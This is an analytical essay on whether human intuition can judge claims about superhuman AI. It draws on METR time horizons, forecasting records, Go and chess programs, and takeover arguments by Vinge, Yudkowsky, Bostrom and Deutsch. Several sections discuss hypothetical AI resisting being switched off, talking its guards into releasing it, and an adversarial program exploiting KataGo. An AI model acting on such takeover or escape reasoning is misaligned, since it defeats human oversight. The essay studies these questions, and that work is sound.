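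The measure is less regular than the formula suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They used the data to determine how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They add that there is no reason to expect the pattern to continue for tasks longer than those in the current data.

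Task length also explains only part of why an AI succeeds at some tasks and fails at others. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows only that a task takes two hours can't tell which group it belongs to.

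### Trouble at the top of the scale

The most capable systems matter most for a test of intuition, but measurements of them are the least certain. In early 2026 METR had few tasks that the best models could not do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) points out that this affects safety, because developers had shown what their systems could not do by pointing to tests the systems failed, and such tests were running out.

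METR's November update includes much longer tasks, but METR can't keep adding longer ones indefinitely. If a one-week horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 65 working years within three and a half years, and nobody can time a person on a task that long.

The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks also matters. When METR moved to a larger set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from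 109 days to 89 (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

A more basic criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Each has clear instructions and usually a program that scores the result. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. For the November update, it added tasks that need more judgment, such as designing new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

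*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares test results with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own employees' use of AI. The comparison uses time horizons, meaning the length of task at which a system succeeds 80 percent of the time. Horizons estimated from general test scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the conversion of scores into horizons, and some, as Naam discusses, from requests that nobody could have carried out. But even a gap a quarter of that size would be too large for a scale meant to show exactly where human judgment fails.

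### One score from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each AI system by finding the values that best fit the scores. This puts systems that took different tests on the same scale, much as examiners compare students who sat different papers.

The units of Epoch's scale are arbitrary, because Epoch fixed it by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. These scores do not mean that GPT-5 is 15 percent more capable, just as 30 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 15. Nguyen and Fithian see this as a trade-off of combining many tests, since Epoch's points, unlike METR's hours, have no meaning outside the statistics.

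Dividing one gain by another removes the units, however, just as a temperature rise that is twice another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. METR compared gains on the index this way when it studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes its finding that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

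Even a ratio of gains assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives reasons to doubt this. People choose which tests to build, and may build many that separate today's best systems and few that would show differences elsewhere. The tests also overlap, so 20 that show the same trend might provide only as much information as three independent ones.

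### Speed, copies and human review

Some ratios between AI and human work have clearer units. In October 2026, CNN reported that about 950 agents running Anthropic's model Claude had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. Anthropic said the agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists use to edit genes. The search took about 20,000 agent-hours (950 × 21). A person working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, would need about ten years to work that many hours.

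An agent-hour is not equivalent to a person's hour, though. In one hour, an agent may do several hours of human work on a task it can complete, or nothing useful on a task it can't. The total also doesn't amount to a ten-year project. A long project in METR's sense is one where each step depends on what the previous steps revealed, such as repairing a complicated program in which every fix exposes another fault. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Searching an enormous text can be divided up in the same way, and so, it seems, can searching DNA databases.

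Nor can anyone treat 950 agents as 950 people, because copies of one model vary less than people do. A manager who gives a hard problem to many employees can hope that at least one of them will see it differently. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same AI on the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, whereas a statistical model that treated the runs as independent predicted about 60 percent. Someone who judged the copies by her experience of human teams might overestimate how often a second attempt would succeed or a second reviewer would catch a mistake. In this case, researchers can measure how copies differ from human teams and predict the likely direction of the error.

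The number of actions an AI takes for each one a person reviews is more relevant to intuition, because people need feedback to calibrate their judgment. Hypothetically, if each of the 950 agents acted every 10 seconds, together they would take 342,000 actions an hour. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each action could check 120 an hour, or about one in 2,850, compared with one in three if there were only one agent.

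This ratio does have a natural dividing point, at one action per review. Beyond it, people don't see everything the system does, but their intuition doesn't necessarily fail. The head of a large company sees far less than one in 2,850 of her employees' actions, and may still have good intuitions about the company, because she learns the results that matter from accounts and complaints and has long experience of what employees tend to do when nobody is watching. Whether a reviewer's small sample of an AI's actions is enough depends on how similar the unseen actions are to the ones checked, which the ratio doesn't measure.

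### Is there any single scale?

All of this assumes that one scale can measure both AI systems and people. In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium. He pointed out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. He concluded that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, and that AI systems will be different from people rather than above them.

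He also wrote in his essay that there was no evidence that AI performance was growing exponentially. METR has since found exponential growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, so this is out of date. His point about dimensions doesn't depend on that claim, because one kind of ability can double every few months while another barely changes.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop the objection. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them. They argue that for any formula that combines them into one score, there is another that is about as reasonable and gives a very different result.

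The difficulty arises even within mathematics. The post on benchmarks describes two AI systems taking FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems in four tiers. One solved about 40 percent of the problems in the first three tiers and 20 percent in the hardest. The other solved about 60 percent in the first three tiers and 5 percent in the hardest.

| | First three tiers | Hardest tier | Average | Average if the hardest tier counts double |
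|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 40% | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| The other | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 23% |

The second system is better on a plain average, and the first is better if the hardest problems count double.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman skill with mistakes that few humans would make. An image classifier can recognize objects under a huge range of conditions and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They think such a mistake shows little about a system's other abilities, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't show that people are unintelligent. A high score on an IQ test also doesn't show that an AI can do what a person with that score can do, because the other abilities that may go along with the score in people need not do so in a machine.

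Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest that the stranger a mind is, the easier it is to miss what it is doing. If they are right, people may misjudge AI long before it outperforms them overall. We often infer one ability from another. For example, someone who discusses contract law fluently can probably count the pages of the contract. An AI might be able to do the first but not the second, even if it is worse than people at most things. This is the problem described earlier, in which a case separates features people are used to finding together. Strangeness might therefore be a better parameter than capability, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel offer no way to measure it.

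### What a general factor can and can't do

One reply is that a scale can be useful without being the only correct one. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and proposed a general factor behind the results. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found a similar pattern in language models. Three numbers per model accounted for about 97 percent of the variation in scores across a set of standard tests, and the first number alone accounted for most of it. A developer who knows a new model's scores on some of these tests can predict its other scores fairly well without having to define "intelligence".

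Nguyen and Fithian also give each AI a single ability number, and after rescaling, these numbers match METR's time horizons almost exactly. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sets of figures come from the same software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian say they assume that one number per system and one per task are enough. The poor results on METR's judgment tasks suggest that a factor based on problems with checkable answers may predict much less about other work.

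Kevin Kelly's conclusion also goes further than his argument. A system that does better than another at everything is more capable, however the abilities are weighted. A system that outperforms the best humans in nearly all fields would be superhuman in an ordinary sense, even if nobody could say by how much. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider such a system possible but less likely than one that combines great strengths with surprising weaknesses. The second kind could still be dangerous if its strengths were the ones that matter in a conflict with people.

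### How far the comparison with physics goes

The comparison works best for predicting whether an AI will finish a task. The ratio of a task's length to the system's time horizon has no units, the chance of failure rises with it in a roughly known way, and METR can keep testing systems as long as it has long enough tasks. But the ratio predicts the AI's errors, while the argument from range concerns the errors people make. People could predict a system's failures well even if it fails more often on long tasks.

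To find where intuition fails, researchers would have to record what people expect of systems with horizons of, say, a minute, an hour and a week, then compare those expectations with what the systems did. If the errors grew steadily with the horizon, researchers could begin to form a rule like the physicists'. They could make this comparison for a question such as whether a system will complete a job. It would be much harder to make for the engineer's fourth step, that more capable systems with conflicting goals will take control, because there are no such systems to observe.

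The horizon might also be the wrong parameter for that step. Skill at long software tasks may matter less for a takeover than a system's goals, or whether people can switch it off. Physicists can use well-tested theories to identify which parameter matters. The engineer has no such theory about minds, so she has to ask which features of a superhuman system resemble things she has experience with.

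## Do claims about superhuman minds fall outside the tested range?

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought experience would be almost no help in judging minds greater than our own. As a young writer, he tried to write a story about such a mind. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on reasoning about smarter minds, quotes his account of how the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else".

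In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) applied the editor's point to forecasting. He expected technology to produce superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and called this event a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded". He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge distinguished weakly from strongly superhuman minds. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human one but faster. Suppose you are locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. You have a year to think for every half minute of theirs, and Vinge had little doubt that you could eventually give them helpful-sounding advice that would lead them to free you. A strongly superhuman mind would also think better. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any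 human insight.

Yet Vinge also wrote about what might follow the singularity, including human extinction and minds that copy and merge parts of themselves. He admitted that he had only analogies to go on, mainly the rise of humans among the animals. But an analogy is a kind of model, so if every model fails at the singularity, his essay gives no more reason to expect extinction than a golden age. Anyone who finds the comparison with animals informative must think that some of what people know still applies after the singularity.

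### Judging every mind by human ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, explained why intuition might fail for superhuman minds in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The only powerful minds our ancestors met were human, so they could predict a rival by imagining themselves in his place. This shortcut lets people predict other humans despite the complexity of the brain, but people also use it on minds that are nothing like theirs. Yudkowsky's example is the old magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists presumably didn't consider whether an insect would find her attractive.

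He also cites a 1996 experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. People who said God could be everywhere at once heard stories about God and retold them as if God were in one place and did one thing at a time. Others heard the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimeter of the Earth. They too treated it as humanlike, though less strongly. The experiment tested how people remember stories, and there was no real Uncomp to compare their answers with. Still, the results suggest that telling people a mind is different doesn't stop them from picturing it as human.

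Yudkowsky thinks people also misjudge how far intelligence can extend beyond the human level. His essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) replaces the everyday scale of intelligence, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein, with a longer one on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the bottom. He places the last two almost together because their brains have the same parts, with at most minor genetic differences. If he is right, everything people know about clever opponents comes from a tiny part of the scale.

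The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw this drawing at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein belonged far to the right. He had a point. The drawing shows how similar the brains are, but a small difference between brains can make a large difference in what people achieve. Of the two men in the drawing, only Einstein could have produced general relativity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object to both versions, since they deny that any single line can represent intelligence. But Yudkowsky's argument works without the line, because it requires only that minds could differ from ours far more than people differ from one another, as animal minds already do.

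### Faster, more numerous or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a finer division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, describes three forms:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that is beyond humans in practice.

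Bostrom thought that each form could eventually create the others. But people have much more experience relevant to some forms than to others. To judge a speed superintelligence, the engineer who finds an AI takeover absurd can ask what a capable person could do with another ten or hundred years, and she can get some idea from history. She should also remember that the rest of the world would not speed up, so a mind that designs an experiment in a second would still have to wait for the cells to grow.

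The nearest examples of collective superintelligence are companies and states, though Bostrom's definition excludes them because it requires a system that vastly outperforms anything that exists now. Companies can still do things no single person could, such as design and build an airliner, and people have long taxed, sued, regulated and overthrown organizations that knew far more than any one person. The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to Yudkowsky on Econlib (2016), thought some AI would plausibly be dangerous, mainly because governments would make it so on purpose, but he found this no scarier than the hostile governments that already exist.

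People can resist organizations partly because organizations consist of people: soldiers refuse orders, clerks leak documents and dictators die. Organizations are also slow. In the reading guide's example, someone steals chewing gum from a Target store. An employee may react at once, but the company as a whole did its thinking months earlier, when it decided how to staff and guard the store. A large group of AI copies might have no disloyal members and might think as a group almost as fast as one copy does alone. Experience with companies and states is therefore a better guide to what such a group could accomplish than to whether people could stop it.

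Quality superintelligence is the hardest to judge because the only comparable gap in intelligence anyone has seen is between humans and other animals, and people have seen it only as the more intelligent side.

### Can people understand whatever a machine can?

The physicist David Deutsch denies that such a gap could open above humans. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) relies on the basic result that any computer with a suitable small set of operations can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory. He takes thinking to be computation and the brain to be such a computer, and concludes that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can" (an AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that can think as broadly as a person). In his view, technology can supply any speed and memory that humans lack. He therefore rejects the idea that people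 could be to machines as insects are to people.

In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch about adults who cannot find the expiry date on a driver's license. According to a literacy survey, they include more than a fifth of Americans. If these people couldn't have invented quantum computing, then not every human can explain everything. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, they lack knowledge and reasons to acquire it. He said that his own relatives quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak when they had to migrate. Patel then raised the similar IQ scores of identical twins who grew up apart. Deutsch suggested that adults might treat such twins alike because of some trait nobody has identified. That is possible, but he could similarly explain away almost any evidence that people differ in ability.

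A commenter in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* pointed out that a kindergartner could learn the symbol manipulations of basic logic and, with enough paper, carry out any computation without knowing what it was for. Carrying out the steps of a thought is therefore different from understanding it. Another participant noted that if there were something humans couldn't think of, they would have no way of noticing.

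Time also matters. A chess program may examine ten million positions in a second. A person checking one position a second for eight hours a day would need almost a year to do the same. Even if Deutsch is right about what people can eventually understand, their first impressions may still be unreliable.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on Deutsch for a narrower claim. Its "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" holds that people can understand the algorithms that let neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, handle cases outside their training data. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithms a network has learned. Researchers can read every number inside a network and still not know how it solves a problem, because the numbers came from training and not from a designer.

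The case for optimism starts from compression. A network can handle new cases only if it has picked up some regularity, and a regularity makes a shorter description possible. For example, one equation and a starting point can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions. So when a network generalizes, there should be a description of what it has learned that is shorter than the network itself. But a description can be much shorter than the network and still be too long for anyone to grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their principle a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless it is true, which gives researchers a reason to hope it is true but no evidence that it is.

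### What people have learned from superhuman systems

Some evidence comes from board games, where people have had superhuman programs for years. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances of winning. The quality of play rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and these were better than earlier novel moves. Some of this may be imitation, but players who had only memorized a program's opening moves would gain little once the game departed from them.

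In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, for ideas missing from human games. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that depended on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices, and then tried new positions. All four did better the second time. But the researchers had kept only ideas that they could first teach to another program, so the result does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

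Mathematics offers a stricter test, because people can check a proof they could not have found. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page proof by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades. *Has an Artificial Intelligence Solved the Invariant Subspace Problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers, which are fairly simple programs that test every step against the rules of logic. As Yudkowsky noted in his chapter, a formal proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten steps, but no person could read the longer one without missing something.

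Proof checkers can also reveal errors in human proofs. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

These results partly support Deutsch, since people can follow a five-page argument that no person found. But a proof is unusually easy to check. If a superhuman system proposed a plan for a company or an army and said it was safe, no program could test every step against agreed rules. People would have to judge the plan by its results or the system's record.

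### Knowing the result without the moves

Chess players have ratings that predict how they will do against one another. If your opponent's rating is *D* points above yours, your expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

In chess, you can expect to score about 24 percent of the points against someone rated 200 points higher than you, and about 1 percent against an engine rated 800 points higher, which is one win or two draws in a hundred games.

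You can predict this without having played such an engine, because the formula links it to opponents you have played. Every 200 points multiplies the stronger side's odds by about 3.2, so 800 points multiplies them by 100. This is extrapolation by a known rule, like the physicists' corrections. The figure is approximate because engines get their ratings mostly by playing one another.

You can't predict the moves of a superhuman chess engine, because if you could, you would play as well as it does. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* concludes that anyone who writes such a program gives up the ability to predict its moves without a machine's help. The programmers of Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could still be sure that it would try to win.

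*Vingean uncertainty* shows how odd it is to be confident about an outcome without being able to predict the moves that lead to it. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5 percent chance. Another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your percentages. On every turn, you assign the same probabilities to both programs' moves, but you expect to beat RandomBlue and lose to Deep Blue. A strange move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while a strange move by Deep Blue probably means it has found something you missed.

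So a person can know none of the actions a superhuman system will take and still correctly predict where they will lead. Vinge's wall blocks only some predictions, so whether superhuman minds lie outside the tested range depends on the kind of claim being made about them. The table sorts these claims by what could calibrate people's judgment of them.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could calibrate judgment |
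|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | It could not predict next year's weather day by day | Well-tested physical theories |
| Who would win | It would defeat people in a struggle for control | Contests with similar rules and starting positions |
| By what means | It would talk its guards into releasing it | Measurements of one method at a time |
| What it would want | It would resist being switched off | Observations of AI systems, if stronger ones resemble weaker ones |
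| How fast it would improve | It would go from average to superhuman within a year | Records of how much each advance speeds up the next |

### Physical limits

People can be most confident about physical limits, because the theories behind them hold for any arrangement of matter, whether or not it is intelligent. AI Impacts, a research group, gives an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. Each time the ball hits a disk, any uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of more than 200 million, so an uncertainty that started at the size of an atom is now as large as a disk. Since nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than that, no mind can predict its path further.

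Limits on prediction like this one rule out omniscience, but they may not protect anyone from a superhuman AI. A pinball player doesn't have to foresee 12 bounces, because she can use the flippers to correct the ball's course when it comes back. Physical limits also didn't stop people from subduing lions.

### Who would win

The chess calculation works because both sides start with equal forces and the rules don't change. A large enough head start can outweigh skill. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction from 2016, says that the best Go program of 1997 beat an 11-year-old only after receiving 11 extra stones. In a struggle with an AI, people would begin with an enormous head start, since they control the buildings, the power stations and the police. Nobody knows how to convert that into rating points. The FAQ accepts that lions would kill a lone human, but says that an AI could use all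 the human technology around it. Yudkowsky likewise thinks it is a mistake to say that intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had ...".

Superior skill is no help in some games. In tic-tac-toe, for example, anyone who knows the right moves can force a draw against any opponent. In other games, brilliance may not help much. The forum essay *Playing in the dark* gives the example of the "Whiz Kids", the young analysts whom US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara brought into the Pentagon in the 1960s. They and their colleagues reasoned carefully about the Vietnam War, and the outcome was catastrophic. This counts against the idea that cleverness solves political conflicts, but it is weak evidence about a much larger gap in intelligence, because the Whiz Kids were only somewhat cleverer than the people around them.

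Even in a fair game, the stronger side can have a hidden weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo by creating positions in which KataGo misjudged large encircled groups of stones, although amateurs could easily beat the program. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and beat KataGo in 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help. Ratings could not have predicted these results, because they are calculated on the assumption that whoever beats a strong player is strong.

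The engineer's fourth step, that more capable systems with conflicting goals will take control, is a claim of this kind. Chess supports it only to the extent that a struggle for control would resemble chess. She can reasonably doubt it because people have a head start, or because AI systems may have weaknesses like KataGo's. She should give much less weight to the fact that she can't imagine how she would lose, since chess players facing a much stronger opponent can't imagine how they will lose either.

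### By what means

A novice can't predict a chess program's moves, but she knows it won't knock the board over. Yudkowsky (2015) uses this example in *Cognitive uncontainability* to show that the same program can exceed a person's imagination in one setting and not in another. The rules of chess determine every possible action, but nobody has a complete list of the actions possible in the world at large. A detailed story about how an AI would take over is therefore probably wrong in its details, whether or not a takeover is likely.

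People can still investigate one method at a time, such as persuasion, where guesses vary widely. The FAQ suggests that a superintelligence might discover a pattern of sounds that hypnotizes anyone who hears it, though it says this seems silly. Others assume a chatbot's words have little effect on people who are sure of what they think.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight Weeks of Stealth AI Persuasion Has Little Effect on Political Views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1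 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

AI can already out-persuade highly skilled people, though its effect is large in one setting and tiny in another. These results are for the systems of 2026, and a much more capable system might do better. Still, they give a measured starting point for judging claims that an AI could, or never could, persuade its guards to let it out.

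### What it would want

People usually work out what someone wants by asking what they would want in that person's place. Yudkowsky thinks this is useless for AI, because any two AI designs might differ more than a person differs from a petunia. Since he wrote this, training on huge amounts of human writing has made AI systems far more humanlike in conversation, but that doesn't establish whether their goals are more humanlike too.

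The psychologist Steven Pinker also separates intelligence from goals, writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" (quoted in Torres, 2017, *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*). He infers that people who fear a power-hungry AI are projecting male ambition onto machines. Torres starts from much the same premise but concludes that an AI might destroy people without hating them, as builders destroy an ant colony. The premise supports neither forecast, because if intelligence doesn't determine goals, we can infer almost nothing about whether a system would want to harm people from the fact that it is superhuman.

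Yudkowsky calls skipping this step the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He finds the same error in arguments that AI will wipe people out and in arguments that it will cure their diseases.

However, some needs might be common to many goals. *Vingean uncertainty* describes finding a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that it moved energy efficiently even if we didn't know what the energy was for. An AI with almost any large project would need energy and materials, and it could not finish if someone switched it off. This gives some support to the engineer's third step, that the systems' goals will conflict with what people want, but only if the systems pursue large projects persistently, which is her second step.

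*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a forum essay, argues from evolutionary biology and game theory that powerful agents that need the same resources more often cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other than fight. But this pattern comes from cases where every agent is powerful, and an AI far more capable than people might have little reason to bargain with them.

Deutsch expects an AGI to be fully a person, with a person's capacity for good and evil. He compares the fear of rogue AGIs to the old fear that rebellious children will reject their parents' values, and recommends giving AGIs full rights and membership in human culture. His argument about universal computation doesn't support this part of his view, because being able to think any thought doesn't determine which thoughts a mind would care about. Unlike an AGI, children also inherit most of their emotional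 makeup from their parents.

### How fast it would improve

Intuitions about the speed of AI progress depend on the scale people have in mind. The FAQ illustrates this with made-up scores for intelligence, on which AI gains a steady two points a year. If the village idiot scores 60 and Einstein 200, AI takes 70 years to get from one to the other, which gives people decades to prepare. If the scores are 90 and 100, as Yudkowsky's drawing would suggest, it takes five years.

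The larger disagreement is about whether AI that improves AI would set off runaway improvement. The FAQ describes a system that takes nine days to make its first breakthrough and becomes 10 percent faster with each one. The second breakthrough then takes 9/1.1 days, the third 9/1.1², and so on. The total never exceeds 99 days, however many breakthroughs there are, so physical limits would have to stop the process before then.

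That calculation assumes that breakthroughs stay equally hard to find. If each takes 10 percent more work than the last, the extra work cancels the gain in speed, and the system makes one every nine days indefinitely. If each takes 20 percent more work, progress slows, and the eleventh takes about three weeks. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls this question the returns on cognitive reinvestment and identifies it as the key issue.

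Ten percentage points therefore separate an explosion from a steady pace, and another ten separate a steady pace from a slowdown. A laboratory might be able to estimate these percentages from its own records, but nobody could learn them from everyday life, because getting better at a job does not give a person a faster brain.

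## Have AI researchers' intuitions predicted what AI could do?

Researchers who build AI know far more about it than the engineer does, so if anyone's intuitions about AI are well calibrated, theirs should be. Some have written down what they expected AI to do and by when. Nearly all the forecasts whose dates have passed are about abilities, so they mainly test the engineer's first step, that companies will build AI systems more capable than any person.

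### Forecasts with prize money

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and his group at Berkeley released MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. The best AI system solved 6.9 percent of them. That August he commissioned forecasts of the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks (standard tests of AI) for each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question.

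*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares forecasts for June 2022 with the results. Forecasters expected the best system to score 12.7 percent on MATH, and it scored 50.3 percent. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1 percent, and the best system scored about 68 percent. They had considered both results very unlikely. Their forecasts were also somewhat too low on a test of understanding videos, but somewhat too high on a test that uses images altered to fool the AI.

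These forecasters predicted that scores on MATH would pass 50 percent in 2025. The forecast surprised Steinhardt, who thought it was bold, but scores passed 50 percent three years earlier than predicted. He thinks the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. His evidence is thin, but at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model.

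Bad luck explains only part of the error in the 12.7 percent forecast. Google announced Minerva, the model that scored 50.3 percent, on the day the question closed. The best score until then was about 7 percent, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast would have been slightly too high. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. They gave only about a one in four chance that it would be higher than the 50.3 percent that Minerva reached in 2022.

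The next year's forecasts were better. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best scores in June 2023 were 69.6 percent on MATH and 86.4 percent on MMLU. He had published his own forecasts this time, and both results fell near the middle of his range. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Even after a year of feedback, the Hypermind forecasters again gave the MMLU result almost no chance.

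Steinhardt also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had listed most of the improvements that raised the MATH score but had forgotten that new models would not only be larger but also learn from more data. AI experts who made formal forecasts in a separate tournament also did fairly well, which he hadn't expected after talking to experts informally. He suspects that they think harder when they have to give numbers and can win a little money, and that the experts who choose to register forecasts may be better at forecasting.

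### Olympiad gold and moving dates

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. Some were about AI and others about subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

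The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| What happened by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
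|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 by solving five of that year's six problems. The same general improvement in language models lay behind all four results in the table, so someone who underestimated that improvement would have been wrong about all four because of a single mistake.

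Surveys of researchers show how unstable less careful estimates can be. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked people who publish at major AI conferences when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, their combined answers gave an even chance of this by 2061. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT came out.

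AI Impacts also asked some of the researchers when machines would be able to take over every occupation. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. But in the 2023 survey, the date for tasks was 2047 and the date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later. At least one of these dates must be badly wrong, and we can't tell which from the researchers' impressions.

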